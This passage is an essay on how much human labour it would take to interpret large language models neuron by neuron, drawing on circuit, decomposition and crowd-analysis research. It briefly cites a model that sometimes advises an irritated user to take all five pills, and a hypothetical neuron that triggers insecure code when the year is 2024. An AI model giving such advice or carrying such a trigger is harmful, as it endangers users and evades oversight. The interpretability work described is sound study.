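A 50-fold saving, like the one Olah reported for the curve circuits, would reduce Kimi K2's 5,900 working years to about 118 if it applied to the whole model. The saving comes from symmetry. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use the following definition:

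f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the picture, g is a rotation and f gives the activations of a family of neurons, such as ten curve detectors at different angles. The equation means that rotating the picture shifts each detector's activation to its neighbour, so an analyst who understands one detector understands the whole family.

The connections can be described more briefly too. Ten curve detectors that feed ten later ones have 100 connections between them. If the strength of a connection depends only on the angle between the two curves, ten templates are enough to describe them all. Olah and his colleagues saw this pattern in the weights, where each later detector gets a positive signal from earlier curves at its own angle and a negative one from curves facing the opposite way. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) confirms, with a handmade replacement circuit, that such a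 short description is enough to rebuild the neurons approximately.

The 2020 team also tried to predict which features a new network would learn. They forced half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and left the other half insensitive to rotation. As the team predicted, the network learned counterparts of many families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, boundaries and the direction of fur. Its accuracy at recognising objects was very poor because the team had made no effort to tune it.

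The saving is limited even in image networks. Olah and colleagues say that finding the families takes a lot of work, and that a description of a family would miss any member's small exceptions or slight differences in wiring. Families of rotated neurons are concentrated in the early layers. Mirror-image pairs are more common in later layers, and a pair at best halves the work. The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 of its roughly 10,000 neurons, so cutting the work on those layers 50-fold would shorten the whole job by only about a tenth.

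Nobody has reported a comparable saving for a whole language model. Text has no obvious counterpart to rotating a picture. A family of neurons for months or countries might share one pattern of connections, and Cammarata mentions that an analyst could count closely related idioms in two languages together. But neurons with similar labels may have different connections. In the curve circuits, the researchers checked both the labels and the connections.

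There is some evidence of symmetry outside vision. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied small networks that learn the operation of a finite group, which is a set of elements, such as the rotations of a square, that combine according to fixed rules. The networks had an approximate form of the same symmetry in each of their two inputs. The team put its explanation to an unusually strict test by turning it into a compact proof about the model's performance, and this worked for a large fraction of the networks trained on the task. However, these networks have only one hidden layer, and their task consists entirely of symmetries, unlike most of what a language model learns.

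The best example of a repeated pattern in language models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier use of the current word and copies the word that followed it. For example, if "Mrs Dalloway" appears on the first page, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Olah said in 2023 that the formation of these heads had caused a visible bump in the training curve of every sufficiently deep transformer he had seen. An analyst who understands one can therefore recognise others, including those in new models. But attention heads are not among the 47 million neurons, so this pattern does little to reduce that count.

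### Larger structures

If neurons form groups with one function each, an analyst could describe the groups instead of every neuron, just as a doctor can treat a heart without describing every cell in it. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* mentions two kinds of large structure in image networks: weight banding, in which the weights of a layer form stripes, and branch specialization, in which separate branches of a network take on different kinds of features. But an analyst who knows that a layer's weights form stripes still has to read its neurons.

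Researchers have found functional groups of neurons in language models, but so far only small ones. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) sets two tests for a group. Removing its neurons must substantially change the model's prediction of the next token, and keeping them while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers must largely preserve it. One group of six neurons is involved in predicting the article "an". Removing the six changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means the predictions are identical. When the researchers kept the six, plus four neurons that are always on, and removed the rest of the MLP computation in six layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

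This is strong evidence about one behaviour. The neurons in other layers and all the attention heads were still working, and the prompts were all about "an". The same work cites a group of 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that adds numbers in base 10. If every neuron in Kimi K2 belonged to exactly one group of 28, there would be about 1.7 million groups, and understanding them at 15 minutes each would take about 210 working years. But a group may take much longer to understand than a single neuron, and a neuron may belong to several groups.

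*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the network differently, splitting each table of weights in a small language model into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece detects one pattern in the activations and responds with one fixed output, scaled up or down. Training favours sets in which only a few pieces matter on any given input and the others can be removed in any combination without harm. One piece in the attention layers, for instance, responds to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before "is".

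The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. The procedure found about 10,000 pieces in use, an average of 205 of which mattered for each token. At 15 minutes per piece, reading them all would take about 1.25 working years, the same as for InceptionV1. The number of pieces seems to depend on the network rather than on the researchers' settings. When the team varied the number of available slots eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. With transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the slots, so an analyst could double the reading by choosing a larger size.

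But there is no sign that this method leaves fewer parts to read. Ten thousand pieces in 67 million parameters is one piece per 6,700 parameters. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model would have about 150 million pieces, three times the number of neurons in Kimi K2, although the pieces would also cover the attention layers. The ratio may well differ in large models. The pieces also give an incomplete account of the model. If it keeps only those marked as important for each token, it predicts text about as well as a model that has had roughly a tenth of the training.

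### Reading less of the network

Pruning weak activations has worked in language models, as Tigges and colleagues showed with Qwen, but it does not reduce the number of neurons to be read, because a neuron that is negligible on one token may be essential on another. Pruning mainly shortens the description of each neuron, and an estimate of five minutes per neuron already assumes that the analyst looks only at strong activations.

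Pruning helps more when the goal is to explain a single output. For each token, Kimi K2 uses eight of the 384 experts and one shared expert in each layer, or about 1.1 million neurons in total. If the same pruning worked on Kimi K2 as on Qwen, with the shared experts left intact, about 200,000 neurons would remain. Reading them at 15 minutes each would still take 25 working years for one token.

Restricting the question saves far more time. At 15 minutes per neuron, reading the roughly 100 neurons that control subject-verb agreement would take 25 hours, and reading the ten in the test on "an" would take two and a half. Both counts come from actual language models, where researchers used a computer search to find the neurons that matter to the chosen behaviour, so nobody had to read the others first. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly propose using their method to decompose a model with only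 the texts relevant to an investigation. They expect this might take substantially fewer resources, though it would not find all of the model's pieces.

Grammar is an easy case because a researcher can generate thousands of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Olah's example of a region for social reasoning is much less well defined. An analyst worried about manipulation might examine such a region, but nobody has shown that one exists in a large language model, or that it would be small. If manipulation draws on most of what the model has learned about people, asking only about manipulation will not reduce the amount of reading by much.

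### Measuring an explanation in bits

Each of these savings replaces a long description with a shorter one, so it would be useful to have a common measure of length. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an explanation as a message to a friend who wants to rebuild the network's activations, and count the bits needed to send it. With a sparse autoencoder, the sender has to say which entries are active for a token and how strongly, which takes at most about

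bits = L × (B + log₂ D)

where L is the number of active entries, B the number of bits for each strength and D the length of the list. For one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a typical autoencoder has 65 active entries out of 25,000. With seven bits for each strength, the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits.

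The measure also penalises descriptions that are too sparse. In the extreme case, the list has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and only one entry is active at a time. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits per token, but it seems to have multiplied the two terms in the formula's bracket. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. Either way, the message is longer than the autoencoder's, although the comparison favours the autoencoder because it rebuilds the activations only approximately.

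Ayonrinde and colleagues then applied the idea to autoencoders trained on pictures of handwritten digits. Autoencoders with short lists learned tiny fragments of digits, while those with very long lists memorised almost whole digits. The autoencoder with the shortest total description learned pen strokes that could be part of several digits, which is probably how a person would describe the digits too.

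These bit counts leave out most of the human work. A computer needs the dictionary only once, so the bits needed to send it become negligible as the number of texts grows. A person has to learn what each of its 25,000 entries means. At five minutes each, that takes just over one working year for one layer of GPT-2. The autoencoder shortened the description of each token by making the dictionary much longer, and a person has to learn the dictionary as well as read the descriptions.

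For this reason, the 2024 paper adds the condition that people must be able to understand each entry separately and then combine the meanings. Otherwise the analyst would also have to consider combinations of entries, and 25,000 entries form about 312 million pairs. Connections between neurons pose the same problem. If a thousand neurons interact in ways that no one can separate, describing each one briefly does not produce a short explanation of the whole group.

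A shorter explanation is also not always easier to understand, and a person may need months to work through a one-line formula. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression, since someone who knows the equation for a pendulum does not need a table of its positions. But they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document and no easier to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as the goal for explanations, but concedes that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing capacity and so represent people poorly.

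The length also depends on how much detail the analyst wants. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes an earlier method of splitting up weights, in which one setting controls the resolution. At zero, all the pieces merge and the method returns the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that leaving out the less active pieces makes an explanation slightly unfaithful, because those pieces can matter in extremely rare cases. They usually consider this worthwhile, because the description becomes drastically shorter and still predicts almost everything that people care about. They suggest a decomposition with adjustable detail, from a rough sketch to a full account. A description's length in bits therefore means little unless the analyst also states how accurately the description reproduces the model.

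Some networks may have no short description. According to *Mathematical Informatics* (2026), most programs cannot be compressed into a much smaller algorithm, and this is particularly relevant to large neural networks. There are 2ⁿ programs of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one program in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. This argument applies to programs chosen at random, though, and a trained network is not random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks generalise by learning regularities in their data, and regularities make compression possible. But some facts, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia, do not follow from any rule, so a complete description of a model that has memorised millions of unrelated facts cannot be much shorter than a list of those facts.

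## Whether knowing the parts explains the whole

In October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an independent research lab, published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 459,000 in all, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. A language model wrote the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated tests. Even if all of them were correct, and Goodfire is right that most neurons have one main job, someone who had read the whole list would know a great deal about the model but might still be unable to explain how it answers a question or predict what it would do with a new one.

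### Skills with no short description

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what each line does. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers have no such compact description of the trained network, and that nobody has yet meaningfully understood anything without a compact description of it.

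Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Players have long tried to distil the game into books, but a student who had learned any small number of rules would still improve considerably by learning the rest. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably likely games at 10¹⁶⁰⁰, based on 800 moves with 100 options each. A fact that rules out half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, and singling out one game would take about 5,300 facts that each halve the number remaining.

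They expect a system that can do many things to be even harder to compress than one that only plays Go, because a description of it has to include the information it stores about every subject. Much of that information, such as the fact that clowns often hold balloons, does not follow from any rule. In 2019 researchers could not readily compress a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not read the compressed versions.

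Physicists avoid a similar problem with gases. They can't describe every atom, but they can make accurate predictions from temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this would work for a brain. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. Neurons in a trained network don't have memories of that kind, but they do differ from one another, so averaging over them would lose most of what matters.

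This is a strong argument that no short description could do the network's job, but an explanation may not need to. An analyst could understand how a model looks up facts about balloons without knowing the facts. Lillicrap and Kording themselves suggest separating compact principles from data that nobody can compress. However, their principles are the network's layout, its objective and its learning rule, and they do not assume that the trained network contains any others. Separating procedures from facts saves an enormous amount of work if the network looks up millions of facts the same way, but very little if it handles each subject differently.

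They leave open whether people will eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, whether someone will prove that people can't, or whether only some superhuman successor will manage it.

### The wrong level of detail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are more concerned about the kind of knowledge researchers have. Their example, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, is a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to know how the gears fit together, not how quantum fields behave, even though those fields determine everything the differential does. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a person could similarly know everything about a model's weights, activations and training and still be perplexed when it did something nobody intended.

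Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained fully what every number in the program meant, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing one would affect the program's behaviour. They would not have put in a part without knowing what it was for. A neuron's label is much weaker knowledge, closer to a biochemist's suspicion that some protein plays a role in Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares think that interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had, though they did not calculate this figure.

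They do admire some of the research. In late 2024, Transluce demonstrated a tool that used its neuron descriptions to investigate why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Some of the most active neurons were related to the September 11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work, but noted that fixing the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial.

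The comparison with Deep Blue also gives the other side some support. Deep Blue's engineers could not predict its next move without running it. If they could, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. But they did know that it was searching for good chess moves and had no other purpose. People want this kind of knowledge about a language model, and it doesn't require predicting every output. Labelled neurons are also closer to gears than to quantum fields, because a label like "Adds John where a John is called for" already describes what a part does. The remaining work is to find out how such parts fit together.

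### Labels as variable names

Olah doesn't think labels explain a network either. He treats them as variable names. He had spent so long with InceptionV1 that he knew what neuron 4C447 was, but anyone else needs a more suggestive name. The weights correspond to the program's code. For example, a neuron for dog heads facing right excites a neuron for a dog's head and neck, but only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. An analyst who doubts the dog-head label can examine the weights that feed that neuron, then the weights before those, and so on back to the pixels.

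Olah compares understanding a large network to reverse engineering the Linux kernel. He also points out that nobody concludes that people can't understand cells just because biology is difficult. He suggests starting with small portions of a network that people can understand rigorously and gradually extending them. In 2020, when most researchers were looking for simple explanations of a network's entire behaviour, Olah and colleagues had already proposed zooming in on a network as microscopists did on living tissue.

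Biology is a less encouraging comparison than the Linux kernel, because people designed the kernel and divided it into parts with separate jobs, whereas nobody designed a cell. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath think AI models are more like organisms, because their mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them, so studying them is closer to natural science than to engineering. Biologists have learned enough to cure many diseases without being able to predict everything a cell will do. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, point out that biochemists understand organs far better than researchers understand AI models, even though researchers can read every number in a model and biochemists cannot read the position of every atom in an organ. They attribute this partly to biochemistry being much older and better funded, but also take it as a sign that interpreting AI is hard.

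The best evidence for Olah's approach is still the curve circuit that researchers rebuilt by hand. *Curve Detectors*, an early study of curve-detecting neurons, describes the original hope that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse engineering a network completely. Lillicrap and Kording had suggested that a useful explanation of this kind would let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. The handmade circuit in *Curve Circuits* passes this demanding test on a small scale.

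But Lillicrap and Kording would probably not be surprised. They expect people to build good models where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. A curve is also simple. A handmade circuit that recognised balloons in all their variety would be better evidence against their view.

### How two correct labels can mislead

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the connection between two parts matters more than the label on either part. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million learned features, then traced how the features influenced one another on particular prompts.

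Researchers labelled one group of features "can't answer" because it is active when the model declines to answer for lack of information. They labelled features in another group "known entity" and "known answer" because these are active when the model has information about the person or thing in the question. Both labels seem right. Someone who had only the labels would expect the model to answer when it has the information and to decline when it doesn't.

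The connections are less sensible. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens it. A familiar name suppresses it. With invented numbers, the arrangement looks like this:

can't answer = max(0, 1 + unfamiliar name − 2 × known entity)

The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model doesn't recognize the name, so the total is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and the model declines to answer. For Michael Jordan, the total is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. Because this is negative, "can't answer" is zero, and the model replies "Basketball".

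Then they asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model recognises his name, though less strongly than Jordan's. If "known entity" is 0.5, the total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and nothing stops the model from answering. But it could not recall a paper by Karpathy, and instead named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known member of their own team, the model answered that it could not confidently name one.

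The model gives a false answer because recognising a person suppresses its admission of ignorance, although no part of the circuit is specifically for inventing citations. This suppression works well as long as the model knows the relevant facts about everyone it recognises. The researchers tested this explanation by activating the "known answer" feature on the question about Batson, which made the model invent a paper. Suppressing the known-entity and known-answer features on the question about Karpathy eventually made it decline to answer.

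This supports the claim that a list of labels is not enough, but it also shows that a few labels and the signs of their connections can be very informative. A person who knows the circuit can predict that the model will be least reliable about people whose names it recognizes but whose work it can't recall, which neither label alone would suggest. The account is still incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get clear effects, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

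### From one answer to harder behaviour

Arora and colleagues studied questions about state capitals, which take only two steps to answer. For the question about the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially influenced the answer. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, naming a capital and naming Austin. Changing the activations of any group except the one for states changed the model's answer, mostly in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

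This is a good explanation of one answer, but the complete list of labels would not have been enough to produce it. One neuron that helps produce "Austin" is labeled "words ending in 'un'", so a search of the list for Austin would miss it. The researchers found it by measuring its influence on the answer. They also left most of the 257 neurons out of the explanation, and they acknowledge as a limitation of their method that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

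Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *ADAG* by automating the interpretation. Their software calculates which earlier words drove each neuron and which possible answers the neuron made more or less likely, then groups neurons with similar results. One AI model describes each group, and another checks the description by using it to predict those influences. In a sample of neurons from every layer, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the activations only in the first three layers, so a label based on nearby text is likely to miss the influence of words further back.

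The automatic descriptions of the groups in the Dallas circuit explained what activates the neurons about as well as an expert's descriptions did, and explained how the neurons affect the answer better. But most of the groups had little effect when the researchers silenced them one at a time. Either these groups contribute very little, or other groups make up for them. A few groups did have a large effect. For example, silencing the group for Dallas and Texas reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

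The team then studied a case closer to a safety problem. In one prompt, a hurried user complains about ridiculous advice, has five pills left and can't remember which to take next. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. The software sorted the neurons that influence the model's reply into 20 groups. The researchers then silenced or doubled each group and collected 50 replies.

| Label of the group | Harmful replies when silenced | Harmful replies when doubled |
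|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as their labels suggest. The second responds to the word "ridiculous", and it is useful to learn that an irritated remark makes dangerous advice more likely. The last two are confusing because their effects are the opposite of what their labels suggest. Silencing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful replies, and silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. The labels may be wrong, or they may describe only when the neurons are active and not the effect of changing them. Fifty replies are also too few to interpret small differences, such as the one between 28% and 38%.

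In research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they explained only a small fraction of what was happening in the model. When their method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking it takes longer.

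Their medical examples include a clear case and a muddled one. Given the textbook symptoms of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the model activated features for that condition before anyone had named it, and these led it to suggest asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the features, it suggested asking about a symptom of gallbladder disease instead. Another patient had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, which suggest heart failure, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question was sensible, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another. Several mechanisms usually work in parallel. In the Dallas example, the model has a direct shortcut from the city to Austin as well as the two-step route. The researchers concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe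 the model faithfully.

One way around this is to train models with fewer connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an ordinary network as a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In these models, the researchers found small circuits that perform simple handmade tasks, and the neurons in those circuits often match natural concepts. Making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable. The method helps people who are willing to use a weaker model, but it doesn't explain existing models.

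### Different inputs, different circuits

The choice of prompts also affects how understandable a model seems. testingthewaters argued in November 2026 that an explanation is valuable if it predicts what the model will do in unfamiliar situations, and proposed testing whether it is more informative than the prompt alone. Anyone who reads the question about Dallas can guess that the model will answer "Austin", so an explanation that predicts this adds little. The circuit behind the invented citation is more informative, because the question about Karpathy gives no hint that the answer will be false.

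The post reports no experiments, but earlier work supports its concern. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits made of attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the connections between them. To test a circuit, they kept it intact, replaced all other activations with those from a different prompt, and measured how far the model still preferred the right answer to a wrong one:

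faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing kept) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with nothing kept)

If the preference is 10 for the full model and 0 when none of its parts are kept, a circuit that restores a preference of 9.3 has a faithfulness of 0.93.

One of their tasks is to name what a box contains, given a list of which object is in which box. The researchers found a circuit for this in a Qwen model using questions about the first object in the list. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. To a person these are the same task, and a researcher who had tested only the first position would have believed that the circuit explained it.

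The team compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in the other seven, neither did. These counts somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the researchers treated any shortfall larger than the expected noise as a failure and limited every circuit to 5% of the connections. Some mechanisms were also quite general. Every circuit for continuing a repeated sequence worked on all variants of that task.

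A high faithfulness score does not even show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and looked for one circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than circuits found for each task separately. But the separate circuits failed on each other's tasks, and 70% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in only one of the separate circuits. The search had combined two mechanisms. The researchers knew this in advance because they had mixed the tasks deliberately. Someone who mixed two mechanisms by accident might spend months looking for a single explanation for both.

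Other researchers have found problems with the scores themselves. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that agreement on one input is weak evidence because two different functions can have the same value at a single point. It adds that as researchers add connections to a circuit, its output on that input can move further from the model's, even while its overall algorithm becomes more accurate. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by the same search method, and shows that the more faithful one is sometimes worse on new prompts. In one setting, among the pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly, the more faithful circuit performed worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

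Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. Their software groups prompts that depend on similar connections, then finds a separate circuit for each group, which the researchers treat as a hypothesis to test. This should prevent some accidental mixtures, but it leaves people with more circuits to understand. The software can only sort prompts that someone has collected, so it can't reveal kinds of input that nobody thought to include.

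## How many people could share the analysis

The first serious attempt to analyse a network as a group was the Circuits collaboration on InceptionV1, which began in 2020. Nine people, including Olah and Cammarata, wrote its introduction. They called the network's roughly 10,000 neurons a large number, but one that "a group effort could attack", and proposed to go through them one at a time along with their connections. The collaboration published its findings as short articles in the online journal Distill, usually on a single circuit or a small family of neurons. Anyone could join an open chat channel, and the journal invited experts in neighbouring fields to add critical comments.

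The broadest survey covered the first five layers of InceptionV1, about a tenth of the network. It grew out of Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. The researchers sorted the neurons into families and provided the list as downloadable files. They devoted whole articles to some neurons and a few minutes to many others, and they suspected that only some of the families were real and the rest were just convenient groupings.

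The group also seems to have missed some curve features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports several that do not appear in the well-known family of curve neurons. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, so Cammarata might reply that the autoencoders created some of these features. But if the features are real, nine people, even with an open invitation to others, did not fully account for even the most studied part of the network.

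The collaboration was also less divided than it sounds. *Curve Circuits* mentions that it is hard to separate the authors' contributions to different papers in the series. A few people who talked all the time and knew the neurons the others were studying did most of the work. This is encouraging for small teams, but it is weak evidence of what a thousand strangers could do.

People who don't know each other need a shared record to work from, and OpenAI's *Microscope* was an early one. It gave every neuron in several commonly studied image models a page of visualizations with a permanent address. If someone wrote that the car detector combines a particular wheel neuron with a particular window neuron, a reader who doubted it could look up all three. Producing the visualizations could take hundreds of hours of computing on graphics processors, but afterwards a researcher could inspect a neuron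 in seconds instead of minutes. The site didn't explain what the neurons did, so visitors had to interpret the visualizations themselves.

Neuronpedia, a public website about the insides of AI models, began in 2023 as a game in which visitors explained the neurons of GPT-2 Small, a very small model (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the players explained at most about 27% of them, and less if several people explained the same neuron.

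Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. By March 2025 Neuronpedia held over 50 million explanations, far more than players could have written. Its *Introduction* now lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models, less than a fifth of the number in Kimi K2. Outsiders can also help study circuits. Anthropic published diagrams of traced circuits that it had not yet analysed and invited the community to look for interesting ones.

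### A thousand people, or a hundred thousand

In the 2021 interview, Olah said that having 1,000 people systematically audit networks "doesn't seem entirely crazy" if a great deal depended on the result. Wiblin could imagine 10,000 or even 100,000 people doing this work if neural networks came to make up a large fraction of the economy. For comparison, Olah mentioned the people who analyse the security of the internet, and Wiblin mentioned those who design cars not to crash.

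At the earlier estimate of 5,900 working years for Kimi K2, 1,000 people would need about six years and 100,000 people about three weeks. Neither figure includes training. If each person spent 160 hours learning to read neurons, training 100,000 people would take 8,000 working years, more than the analysis, while training 1,000 would take only 80. Wiblin's larger workforce therefore makes much more sense as a permanent profession that reads one model after another than as a group assembled for a single audit.

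### How a collective analysis would work

If 1,000 trained people set out to read Kimi K2's 47 million neurons, they would first need a shared atlas with a page for each neuron. Each page would hold the texts that activate the neuron most, its strongest connections, a description in words, and the description's score on new examples. It would also have to name the exact version of the model, because a description written for one version may be wrong for another. OpenAI's researchers mention that people confused five versions of InceptionV1.

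Each person would then take about 47,000 neurons. Assigning them at random would be simple, but it would split up nearly every circuit, because two connected neurons would have only a one in 1,000 chance of going to the same person. Giving each person neurons that are strongly connected to one another would be better. How much this helps depends on whether the network falls into fairly separate groups, which nobody has shown for a large language model. The organisers could also assign some neurons by subject, so that someone who knows medicine reads the medical ones.

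A second person should read some of the neurons without seeing the first person's notes. Comparing the wording of two descriptions is not very informative, because people describe the same thing differently. A better test is whether both descriptions predict the neuron's activations on new texts. Readers will also make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a neuron has anything to do with deception, and there the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

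kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each flag 1% of neurons. If they flagged them at random, they would still agree on 98.02% of neurons (0.99² + 0.01²), because both would leave most unflagged. An agreement of 98.5% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each reader would have flagged only a quarter of the neurons the other flagged. Reporting only the 98.5% would hide this disagreement about the neurons that matter.

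Reading everything twice would double the labour, so the group would probably check a random sample. If it rechecked 1,000 neurons and found no serious mistake, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the descriptions are seriously wrong. Up to about 140,000 neurons in the whole model could still be badly misdescribed.

Nobody could take in 47 million notes, so people would have to summarize them. If each summary condenses 100 notes, the first round produces about 472,000 summaries. A second round reduces these to about 4,700, and a third to about 47, which one person could read in an afternoon. At half an hour per summary, all three rounds would take about 119 working years, which is little compared with the time needed for the reading.

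Rare exceptions can easily get lost when notes are summarized. Imagine a neuron that mostly responds to dates but also helps the model write insecure code when the year is 2024. The person who studies the neuron writes this down. The next person has 99 other notes about dates and summarizes all 100 as "dates and calendars". If the note had to pass through three summarizers, the exception would reach the final summary 73% of the time if each had a 90% chance of keeping it, but less than 1% of the time if each had a 20% chance.

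Putting exceptions in a separate, uncondensed list would work better than telling people to keep them all in their summaries. If 1% of the notes contained an exception, each of the 47 final summaries would have to mention about 10,000. The full list of 472,000 exceptions, at 20 words each, would come to 9.4 million words, which one person could read in about 630 hours. However, the list would include only oddities that someone noticed in a single neuron. The features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented citation would have had ordinary notes, because the fault lay in the connection between them.

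Someone with a question also needs a way to get from the summaries back to the evidence. If each summary linked to 100 pages below it, a reader could get from the final summary to a single neuron's page in three steps. That is fine for browsing, but a search by label would miss neurons like the badly labelled one for "Austin". It would often be better to start from something the model wrote, use software to list the neurons that influenced it, and then read their pages.

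When a reader corrects a note, someone has to check whether the summaries that rely on it still hold. If later readers revise 5% of the notes at random, over 99% of the first-round summaries will rely on at least one revised note. The atlas would therefore need to record which notes each summary relies on.

### Proofreading a fly's brain

Neuroscientists have already completed a similarly tedious job by sharing the work. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the 139,255 neurons of a fruit fly's brain and the connections between them. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then corrected its mistakes. For an early batch of 27,706 neurons, *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* credits 100 people with 1,366,543 edits, or about 49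 per neuron.

Proofreading the whole brain took around 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron. At the same rate, 47 million neurons would take about 11,200 person-years.

At first, laboratories around the world corrected the neurons that interested them. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge later corrected most of the rest, with help from volunteers. A shared effort to analyze a language model would probably need the same arrangement, because researchers will gladly study neurons for deception, but somebody may have to pay people to study the ones for punctuation.

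The team measured its accuracy by having people proofread 826 neurons again. The original reconstructions scored 99.2% against the new ones, on a measure that counts both missing and wrongly added volume. But only 44.7% of the receiving ends of synapses were attached to a proofread neuron, because most of them sit on fine twigs that the proofreaders had given less attention. Both figures can hold because twigs take up little volume. Coverage therefore depends on what is counted, and an account of a language model could explain 99% of its activity and still omit many of the connections.

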